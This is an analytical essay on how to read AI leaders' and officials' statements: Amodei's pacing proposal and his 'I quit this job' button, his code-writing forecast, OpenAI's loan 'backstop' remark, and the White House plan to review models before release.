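Alberto described a range of reactions, from people who saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market debut to people who thought pacing was nowhere near enough. The more detailed hostile readings are that Amodei wanted to protect established companies from competition or Anthropic from lawsuits. Both concern his motive, and neither conflicts with reading the essay as a literal proposal, because someone who asks for a rule because it would make him richer still wants the rule.

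Il Foglio made the case about competition most clearly. A company that accepts a burdensome restriction gains an advantage if it then persuades the state to impose the same restriction on its rivals. Amodei's essay fits this pattern, since he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them of other leading companies. But someone who sincerely feared a race would ask for the same thing, because restricting one company doesn't stop the others from racing. The request is therefore weak evidence for either motive.

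The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* added that heavy regulation would strangle new companies. Anthropic's earlier proposal is evidence against this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the proposed rules would cover only developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with 20 employees would be exempt. Lawfare noted that Amodei had repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies.

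The thresholds do not protect Anthropic's large rivals, and they may most burden large developers who let anyone download their models. Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. This is straightforward if the model runs only on the company's servers, but nearly impossible once thousands of people have copies.

The word "cartel" fits one part of the plan fairly well. Companies in a cartel agree to limit what they produce, and Amodei wanted companies to agree to limit their rate of progress. The New Indian Express reported that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that they could do this legally. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would profit. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could catch up. It would hurt Anthropic if Anthropic is ahead and help it if it is behind. Outsiders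 can't easily tell whether Anthropic is ahead, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models.

Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, read the call for regulation as a bid for relief from liability. Such relief would be easy to hide in a safety law. Legislators could write that a company that passes the required tests is not responsible for harm its models cause later, and the company might consider the tests a small burden in return for that protection.

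The November essay contradicts this reading. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability, the law under which people can sue for harm. He added that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued. He also wanted states to remain free, in most areas, to pass stricter safety laws than the federal one, whereas a company looking for legal protection would probably prefer a single national limit.

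Amodei wrote this two months after the first essay, possibly in response to criticism. It is still strong evidence of what he is asking for, because opponents could quote it against Anthropic if its lobbyists later sought immunity. However, his position isn't especially generous to victims. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, so someone harmed by a carefully tested model might get nothing. He was defending existing law, which often works this way, without asking for anything tougher.

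The essay's text supports reading it as a literal proposal that could also benefit the company making it. Il Foglio came close to this view when it compared Amodei to both the preacher who wants alcohol banned on Sundays and the bootlegger who sells more when it is. A person can be both, and evidence that Amodei would gain from the rules does not show that he is pretending to be afraid.

### What companies did

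No leading company adopted the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as compliance. Musk signed the letter in the month he registered xAI, which released its first chatbot, Grok, before the end of the year. Someone can sincerely want a pause that includes every key company, as the letter proposed, and still compete when it doesn't happen. So Musk's conduct doesn't prove he was insincere, although it looks hypocritical and, as a newcomer, he had an obvious interest in making his rivals wait.

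In 2026 OpenAI stopped some work after problems with its own systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported at the end of July that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In September OpenAI gave up plans to release the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after the new model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

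Anthropic's largest delay came without such an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said it would use the time to protect the model against theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and would wait longer if the results weren't good enough by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and planned to try a 14-day version of the waiting period he wanted Congress to impose. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

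Other work continued. Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and IANS reported that smaller research projects were still running. This did not break a promise, because Amodei had never promised to pause. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

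It is more doubtful that Anthropic slowed down by its own standard. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the remaining 46 weeks at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that it significantly weakens Anthropic's position against its competitors, but it has little effect on the overall rate of progress unless other companies do the same.

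Some critics doubted that the delay was voluntary. One, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented this as moral restraint. The same article reported that Anthropic had disclosed in its investor prospectus a postponement of more than a month in late October, and said this was to protect the model from theft. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, which makes the security explanation more credible, but the disclosure offers less support for the claim that the delay was also about how the model behaves. Investors did not seem troubled, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, although other news may have contributed.

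Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators access. METR based its estimate on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with Anthropic staff, which is more than outsiders usually get. Mowshowitz thought the access still fell short of what the companies had promised, because they also wanted to protect their trade secrets.

AI companies have not reached the agreement Amodei wanted. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies choose a common limit on their models' capabilities and stay below it until they are better at monitoring what AI systems do. He suggested basing the limit partly on how well a model predicts text. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's version of this test, where lower is better, and that OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and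 mathematics in models below 0.8. A score like this would be a clearer threshold than "more powerful than GPT-4" was in 2023. But companies test their models on different data, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its score, so companies would first have to agree on how to measure capabilities. Exame noted that Pachocki's essay did not announce an agreement with any other company.

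## Amodei's "I quit this job" button and his forecast about code

Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025, eighteen months before he called on AI companies to slow down. He said that Anthropic might give its models a button for refusing unpleasant work, and that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Both remarks struck many people as wild, but he meant them literally. Anthropic released a limited version of the button five months later. The forecast about code came true late, if at all, depending on whose code one counts.

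### What he said about the button

In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Carmem Domingues, an AI specialist in the audience, asks why Anthropic hired a researcher to study the welfare of AI models. Amodei warns that the topic is "going to make me sound completely insane". He argues that if AI systems do all kinds of things as well as people do, and seem to have many of the same mental capacities, people should at least consider whether those systems have meaningful experiences. He then describes a button marked "I quit this job" that a model could press, which he calls "something we're thinking about starting to deploy". If models pressed it a lot during very unpleasant tasks, he says, people should perhaps pay some attention, though "it doesn't mean you're convinced". He ends, "Sounds crazy, I know. It's probably the craziest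 thing I've said so far."

Amodei attached a condition to the button: "hypothesizing the model did have experience, and that it hated the job enough". This condition affects only what a press of the button would mean, whereas the condition in Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence determines whether anyone acts. Anthropic could install the button without knowing whether its models experience anything, because that uncertainty was the reason for installing it. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that models can suffer might still want the button if it costs almost nothing.

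### How people took it

News reports tended to place the idea further in the future and make it sound more definite than Amodei had. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Floats Idea of Giving AI a 'Quit Job' Button*, wrote that models "might someday" get the button, although Amodei's company was already considering it. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Suggests That AI Deserves Workers’ Rights*, also placed it in the future and called it a big leap to conclude that models should have such rights. Firstpost reported an argument that AI systems which start behaving like humans should be treated more like them. Amodei had asked people to consider a question, which doesn't imply any of these stronger conclusions.

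The word "floats" in the Slashdot headline suggests a trial balloon. The word partly fits, because Amodei had promised nothing and could have dropped the idea. But he was answering an audience question, and nothing suggests that he raised the subject to test the reaction.

Some commenters on Slashdot thought Amodei wasn't serious about the button. One accused him of "trolling for relevance", and another thought it sounded like marketing. Others assumed he was serious and objected. One argued that if anyone suspects models are sentient, it is wrong to make them work at all, so a button would be far too little. Another asked why a model wouldn't press the button constantly, since quitting a task is usually more pleasant than doing it.

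The best objection to the button as a test came from a Reddit user whom Tangermann quotes, who said that AI has no subjective experience and only optimises for the rewards its developers give it, so frequent quitting would be a quirk of training. Whether or not the user is right about experience, a model that felt nothing might well quit the jobs that people complain about, because it has learned from human writing. Amodei allowed for this when he said "it doesn't mean you're convinced", but he didn't explain how anyone could tell whether a model that quit had felt anything.

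### What Anthropic released

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (15 August 2025) announced that the two models could now end chats in its consumer apps when a user was persistently harmful or abusive. Anthropic wrote that it was still "highly uncertain" whether its models have any moral status, but wanted inexpensive ways to reduce the risk in case they do. In tests before its release, Opus 4 showed what the company called apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

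Claude's ability to end chats is much narrower than a button for quitting a job. Claude may use it only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic also instructs it not to leave when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, but the model kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

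The restrictions also make the feature less useful for the purpose Amodei had described, which was to see how often models would quit and at which tasks. A model told to quit only as a last resort will rarely do so, even on tasks it would otherwise quit.

By February 2026 he was describing the feature in the terms he had used in the talk. In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, available in an automatic transcript as StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (2026), he said that about six months earlier Anthropic had given its models "basically" an "I quit this job" button. He said they pressed it very infrequently, usually when the work involved child sexual abuse material or a lot of gore. His description differs considerably from the August announcement, which was about ending abusive chats and did not mention a general right to refuse tasks. Still, the date and purpose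 match, and his account confirms that he had been serious in March.

### "Sounds crazy" as a cue

Amodei's warnings show that he expected people not to believe him. Some readers treated them as an admission that what he said was crazy. One Slashdot commenter wrote, "Yeah, it sounds crazy all right, because it is, actually, crazy."

Someone who is exaggerating has little reason to warn that a claim sounds crazy, since listeners are meant to see that it's absurd. If someone jokes that the office coffee could kill everyone and then adds, "I know that sounds crazy," her colleagues will start to wonder whether she means it. The phrase should therefore make a literal reading more likely, but it doesn't guarantee sincerity, since a salesman can also use it to make an ordinary claim sound daring.

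The phrase "sounds crazy" also doesn't show how committed the speaker is. Amodei used it several times that evening, for a forecast, a hypothetical and a tentative plan, and listeners could tell these apart only by the words around it. He said it "still sounds crazy to many people" that AI could match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. He also said that economic growth of 10% a year would "sound crazy to this audience", but he was asking them to consider it as a hypothetical. The button was a plan that his company had not yet settled on.

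Amodei admitted that he might be wrong and "high on my own supply", but he was doubting beliefs he really held.

### The forecast and its scope

Amodei gave no such warning with his forecast about code. The Council's president, Michael Froman, had asked him whether AI would help people to do more or leave them on the sofa living on a basic income. Amodei used programming as his example. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that a year from then "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it.

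The 90% forecast was therefore due between 10 June and 10 September 2025. "I think we'll be there" makes it a prediction. For all code, due by March 2026, Amodei said only that it "may" happen. Many later accounts left out that word, including AI Productivity's headline, *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was thinking of Anthropic's experience. But Froman had asked about jobs in general, and Amodei then predicted that AI would eventually do everything humans can in every industry, so most listeners would have understood him to mean code written by programmers everywhere. He also didn't say what counts as code, which turned out to matter a great deal.

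### Scoring it for the industry

For the industry as a whole, the prediction almost certainly failed. AI Productivity cites AI's share of code as about 25% at Google in late 2024 and roughly 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025. Both companies reported their own figures, and Google's predates the forecast, but a rise from those levels to 90% by September would have been extraordinary. Six months after the forecast, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it, and the chatbot gave it an F. It cited surveys and put AI's share at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. This evidence points the same way but is weak, because chatbots can misreport surveys.

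The evidence for March 2026 is less clear. The previous summer, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the forecast "complete bullshit" (Gruber 2025) and made a note to return to it after a year, expecting to laugh. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he wrote that AI might well be producing 90% of new code, and probably more. This was a guess, but he explained that it could be true without programmers writing any less, because people were using AI to create software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers write as many lines as before and AI adds ten times as many, AI writes ten of every eleven lines, or about 91%.

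Other observers were less generous. Puck wrote in 2026 that the forecast for all code "didn't quite pan out".

### Scoring it for Anthropic

The forecast was more accurate at Anthropic, where most of the evidence comes from the company itself. The only outside estimate is in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The most careful company figure, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* from June 2026, covers merged code, meaning lines that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase.

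| Date | AI's share of code at Anthropic | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits, merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | 90% "on many teams" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% of merged code, nearer 90% with one-off scripts | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny |
| May 2026 | Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic |

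Much of the disagreement is about which code to count. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It also considers its own figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. For merged code, the prediction was probably far from true in September 2025 and may have come true by the following summer. If throwaway scripts also count, it may have been roughly on time.

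In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction about code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He added "on many teams" and "not uniformly" only after Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code. Redwood Research argued that he never clearly corrected the first statement, so journalists reasonably repeated it. It also pointed out that he has an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his predictions look right, and advised readers not to trust his off-the-cuff remarks much.

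That criticism concerns his accuracy and doesn't show that he was exaggerating in March. Like Yudkowsky with the airstrike sentence, he kept defending the number when he could have called it a figure of speech. He wasn't absurdly overconfident either. Redwood Research interpreted "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and a forecaster who gives 65% should expect to be wrong about a third of the time. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code shortly before the talk, so if the estimate of 50% is right, about half of the predicted rise had happened within seven months.

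### Lines of code and jobs

In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that people had repeatedly misunderstood his forecasts about code. They thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers, but he had meant 90% of lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion". He also said the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic.

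The first part of this account is credible because it matches the original text. Right after the forecast, Amodei said that programmers would still need to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive for a while. Readers who saw only the two sentences with the numbers missed this. Their mistake is partly understandable, because he was answering a question about jobs and expected AI to take over the remaining tasks eventually. The second part is more suspect, because "at least at some places" narrows the claim he made in March in a way that helps him.

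He is right that lines of code are a weak measure. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) suggests possible reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, and much of the extra code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may also be producing code of no research value because they enjoy it. METR notes that Anthropic put the overall speed-up in its research and development at "well short of" a factor of two.

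Amodei made a stronger forecast at Davos in January 2026. Fortune reported that he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Counting lines of code will not show whether this forecast is right, because it includes the design decisions that he had left to programmers in his talk at the Council.

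## OpenAI's loan backstop and the White House plan to vet AI models

Amodei's "I quit this job" button looked a little like a trial balloon when he described it, but Anthropic later released a version of it. An idea is harder to classify when the speaker or their colleagues back away from it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a federal loan guarantee and took the remark back the same night. In May 2026 a White House adviser said that AI models might have to go through a process like the one for new drugs, and his colleagues quickly played this down. Either remark could have been a deliberate test of opinion or a mistake, and the adviser might also have been describing a policy that was still undecided.

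### Why people float ideas

Stephen Hess of the Brookings Institution sorted leaks to the press by motive. In a later version of his list, which appears in Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, officials leak to feel important, to earn a favour from a reporter, to argue for or against a proposal, to settle a grudge, to expose wrongdoing, or to float a trial balloon, which means finding out how people react to a proposal under consideration.

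Hess thought that people who float a proposal as a trial balloon usually want it to fail. Supporters tend to have too much invested in a proposal to risk leaving its fate to the press and the public, and almost any idea attracts opposition more easily than support. An official who dislikes a plan to license AI developers could therefore tell a newspaper about it and let industry opposition defeat it.

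Hess also wrote that one leak can serve several purposes. In *5 on 45*, Hess (2017) said the leaks of the first Trump administration's early weeks fitted none of his categories, because they came from something close to a war between the civil service and the president.

### How deniability pays

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why people hint at things they could say outright. Its main example is a driver who has run a red light and wants to bribe the police officer, but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. The table adds illustrative costs to this example: $200 for the ticket, $50 for the bribe and $5,000 for an arrest. It assumes that half of officers are honest.

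| What the driver says | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about money | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| "If you let me go, I'll pay you $50" | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| "Maybe we could take care of it here" | $50 | $200 | $125 |

The hint is cheapest because a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one can only write the ticket. More generally, let *q* be the share of honest officers, and let *c₀*, *c₁* and *c₂* be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest. The average cost of hinting is

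$$q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0$$

The hint costs the driver least whenever some officers are honest and some are corrupt. An open offer costs more because it replaces *c₁* with the much larger *c₂*, and silence costs more because the driver pays *c₁* every time.

This result depends on honest officers hesitating to act on a remark that corrupt ones would accept. Pinker and colleagues show that hinting would never be the best choice if both kinds of officer were equally likely to act on a remark and that likelihood rose in proportion to its directness. They expect honest officers to hesitate because innocent drivers sometimes say the same things, which gives the driver deniability and means an arrest might not lead to a conviction.

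A government or company that is unsure how people will take an idea is in a similar position. If people hate a formal proposal, the organisation has to defend it or retreat in public, but if an official has only mentioned the idea, the organisation can say that it had no such plan. It can also test opinion in stages, as the driver can, by making each remark a little more direct than the last.

The comparison is imperfect because the driver speaks to one officer, while a public remark reaches supporters and opponents at once. Opponents can campaign against the idea even if the speaker denies having proposed it, so floating an idea in public is riskier than the table suggests.

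A trial balloon has worked if the speaker learns how people react to an idea and they believe her when she disowns it. From outside, an unpopular trial balloon looks the same as a slip of the tongue, since in both cases an executive says something alarming, hears the outcry and withdraws it. If she is equally likely to withdraw it in either case, the withdrawal is no evidence of whether she misspoke or was testing the idea. Better evidence is what her organisation had asked for before anyone reacted, and whether she waited long enough before withdrawing the statement to learn how people would react.

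### Friar's answer about a "backstop"

At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, commented on who should bear the financial risk of building AI, rather than on the dangers of the technology. Her remark is a good test case because OpenAI had put its requests for government help in writing nine days earlier.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government "backstop"* (2025) includes a transcript of the exchange. Friar was explaining how hard it is to pay for chips, and said OpenAI was looking for an ecosystem of banks, private equity and "maybe even" governmental help. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal subsidy, Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said it would make borrowing cheaper and raise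 the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a purchase that lenders will finance.

"So some federal backstop for chip investment?" Krouse asked.

"Exactly," said Friar.

Krouse then asked whether OpenAI was talking to the White House about formalising this. Friar replied that the White House was always bringing the company in to give its expert view. When Krouse asked whether anything tangible was planned, Friar said no, there was "nothing to announce".

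When a government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Suppose a company wants to buy $100 million of chips, and lenders would normally lend it $60 million. With a guarantee they might lend $90 million, so the company would need only $10 million of its own. If it then failed and the used chips sold for $30 million, taxpayers would owe the lenders the remaining $60 million. This explains why many people took Friar's answer as a request for a bailout.

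She corrected herself on LinkedIn that night, writing that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. She said the word "backstop" had muddied her point, which was that the private sector and government both had to play their part in building industrial capacity.

The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major companies building the most advanced models, and that if one failed, "others will take its place" (Albergotti, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, 2025). Sam Altman also denied wanting one, writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). On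 7 November unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

### What OpenAI had asked for

On 27 October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), sent the company's requests in a letter to Michael Kratsios at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI marked the letter as suitable for public release. Lehane asked for two kinds of financial help that bear on Friar's remark, each for different recipients.

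Lehane wanted the government to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for semiconductor factories to their suppliers, electricity grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres. This would help OpenAI directly. He wrote that a broader credit would "lower the effective cost of capital", which was also what Friar wanted from a guarantee.

Separately, he asked for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers. His examples were producers of copper, aluminium, electrical steel, rare earths and chip materials, and makers of grid equipment such as transformers, which can take years to arrive. He did not ask for guarantees on OpenAI's own borrowing.

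Altman's denial was therefore accurate, but narrower than it may have sounded. OpenAI hadn't asked for guarantees for its data centres, but it had asked for a tax credit that would put public money into data centres. On 7 November Altman called the credit "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" (Business Day, 2025). He was right that they differ, because a tax credit costs the government a share of the investment, while a guarantee may cost nothing unless the borrower fails, and then a great deal. But either can leave taxpayers paying part of the cost of building data centres.

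Some of OpenAI's critics did not make clear who would receive the aid. A letter to Sacks and Kratsios, dated 18 November and published by the Senate Banking Committee, said that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants that "could prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers". Lehane had requested them for suppliers. Cheaper electrical transformers would also help OpenAI, so the claim that the aid could prop up its investments is defensible, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI wanted the guarantees for itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the company that she was concerned it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees", which is close to calling Friar's remark a trial balloon.

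### A slip or a float

Friar's explanation is not very convincing. She blamed one word, but she had also said "guarantee", described how a guarantee would affect borrowing, and agreed when Krouse restated the idea. Anyone who heard the whole exchange would have understood her to want federal support for loans to buy chips.

A deliberate trial balloon fits the record even less well. OpenAI was already talking to the White House and had just sent it a public list of requests, so it could have asked about guarantees directly. Friar approached the subject of government hesitantly, and Krouse introduced the word "federal". Friar also withdrew the idea before Sacks responded, so OpenAI would have ended the test before getting the administration's answer. Altman then rejected guarantees so firmly that asking for them later would embarrass the company, whereas someone testing an idea would normally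 leave room to return to it.

Albergotti thought that Friar had caused the fuss inadvertently, and this is the most likely reading. She was probably answering questions she hadn't planned for, and said more than OpenAI had decided to ask for. But the letter shows that OpenAI wanted cheaper capital for data centres, and she may well have already thought a guarantee would be a good way to get it. Nothing in the record requires the explanation that the company staged this, although a careful company could have.

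Whether or not the remark was planned, OpenAI learned within two days that the administration would not support a guarantee and that many people would be furious about one. An accidental remark can be as informative as a planned one, so the fact that OpenAI learned something useful is not evidence that it planned the remark.

### The plan to review models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding unknown weaknesses in software, and shared it only with trusted partners. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was discussing an executive order to create a working group on AI, and that one option was a formal government review of new models. The report, quoted at length in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), cited officials who declined to give their names because the deliberations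 were sensitive. The newspaper also relied on people briefed on the talks, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026).

The White House neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official said that any announcement would come directly from the president and that discussion of possible orders "is speculation", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But White House officials had described their early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Axios also repeated the Times' report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release.

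Two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business on the record that the administration was "studying possibly an executive order". Under such an order, AI systems that might create security weaknesses would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence. Taken literally, Hassett's comparison implies that the government could do the same to an AI model.

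Hassett's colleagues retreated from his remarks the same evening. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy", and senior officials said that Hassett's remarks had been taken out of context, as Attack of the Fanboy reported. The context changes little, since Hassett's "possibly" makes the order less certain but nothing in the longer quotation softens his comparison with drugs.

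Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, a summary of Politico's reporting, quoted a technology lobbyist who said "There is no clarity" and that White House factions wanted different things. The Daily Signal's headline, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026), similarly described the substance of the planned orders as unsettled.

### From a cancelled ceremony to a signed order

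By the third week of May, officials had a draft that made the reviews voluntary. The White House invited leaders of the biggest AI companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, pointed out that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet "a few last-minute calls" were still enough to stop it.

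Sacks, who no longer held his official post, had made one of those calls. He had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated he would not oppose it, according to Fortune (2026). He then told Trump that voluntary vetting could work like a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could make it compulsory. Elsewhere in Trump's coalition, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged him to sign the order and asked for more oversight, Gizmodo reported.

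Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, without a public ceremony. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

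| Version | Would companies have to take part? | What the government would get |
|---|---|---|
| Early drafts, as insiders later described them | Yes | Access to models before release |
| Hassett's description, 6 May | Apparently | Proof of safety before release |
| Draft for signing, 21 May | No | Up to 90 days' access |
| Signed order, 2 June | No | Up to 30 days' access |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the last two versions: the shorter access period and a formal role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

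Sacks praised the signed order and said that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order says only that nothing in its section on AI models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Congress could still create one by law, and a later president could replace the order, a possibility that had worried Sacks in May.

### A test of opinion or an internal dispute

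Parts of this history fit a trial balloon. The first report relied on unnamed officials, the White House avoided confirming it, and the final plan was milder than the one Hassett described. The publicity was also useful to some people. An AI industry source told The Daily Signal that Democrats had become more willing to negotiate on Trump's proposed federal AI law after hearing about compulsory vetting.

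But officials disagreed about what the plan was, which suggests they weren't testing a single one. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reported that some wanted to require vetting for every new model, while others wanted it only as a condition for government contracts. According to TechCentral.ie, Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were in a middle camp that favoured voluntary access. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* described a months-long "turf war" in which Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted stronger protection, while Sacks and Kratsios feared that rules would stifle innovation.

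These accounts come mostly from unnamed people who may have taken sides, but officials' public actions support them. Wiles contradicted Hassett within a day. The White House invited people to a ceremony and then cancelled it. An administration that only wanted to test reactions had no reason to let the plan get that far. The White House had also briefed the companies privately before the Times published its story, so it didn't need press coverage to learn their views.

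The milder final order is also weak evidence that the White House was testing public reaction. The early drafts made sharing compulsory, but the Times' first report, published before the public had reacted, already mentioned officials who wanted access without the power to block a release. The only change that clearly followed the late-May objections was the cut from 90 days to 30.

The evidence therefore suggests an unsettled internal dispute. Someone involved may still have leaked the plan as a trial balloon and, based on Hess's observation, could have been an opponent who wanted companies to attack it. Nobody has identified the sources, so this remains a guess. Hassett spoke openly, and the simplest explanation for his remark is that he was describing the version he favoured. The Daily Signal reported that he wanted every AI laboratory to undergo a safety review before releasing a new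 model.

### What the government did next

Within weeks of the administration signing a voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic after a dispute about the safety of Mythos and Fable, a related model for consumers. Bessent had earlier pressed the company to take the models down voluntarily. The department lifted the controls in early July, but people familiar with the matter told The Straits Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were treating the June order as mandatory, although its text did not require compliance.

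Trump's public statements, including his "hoax" remark, were much more dismissive. When reporters asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He was more worried about losing to China. These statements don't contradict the June order, which covers cyberattacks and doesn't mention extinction. But a reader who took "hoax" as a guide to policy would have wrongly expected the government to leave the companies alone.

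On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord made the companies mostly responsible for checking themselves.

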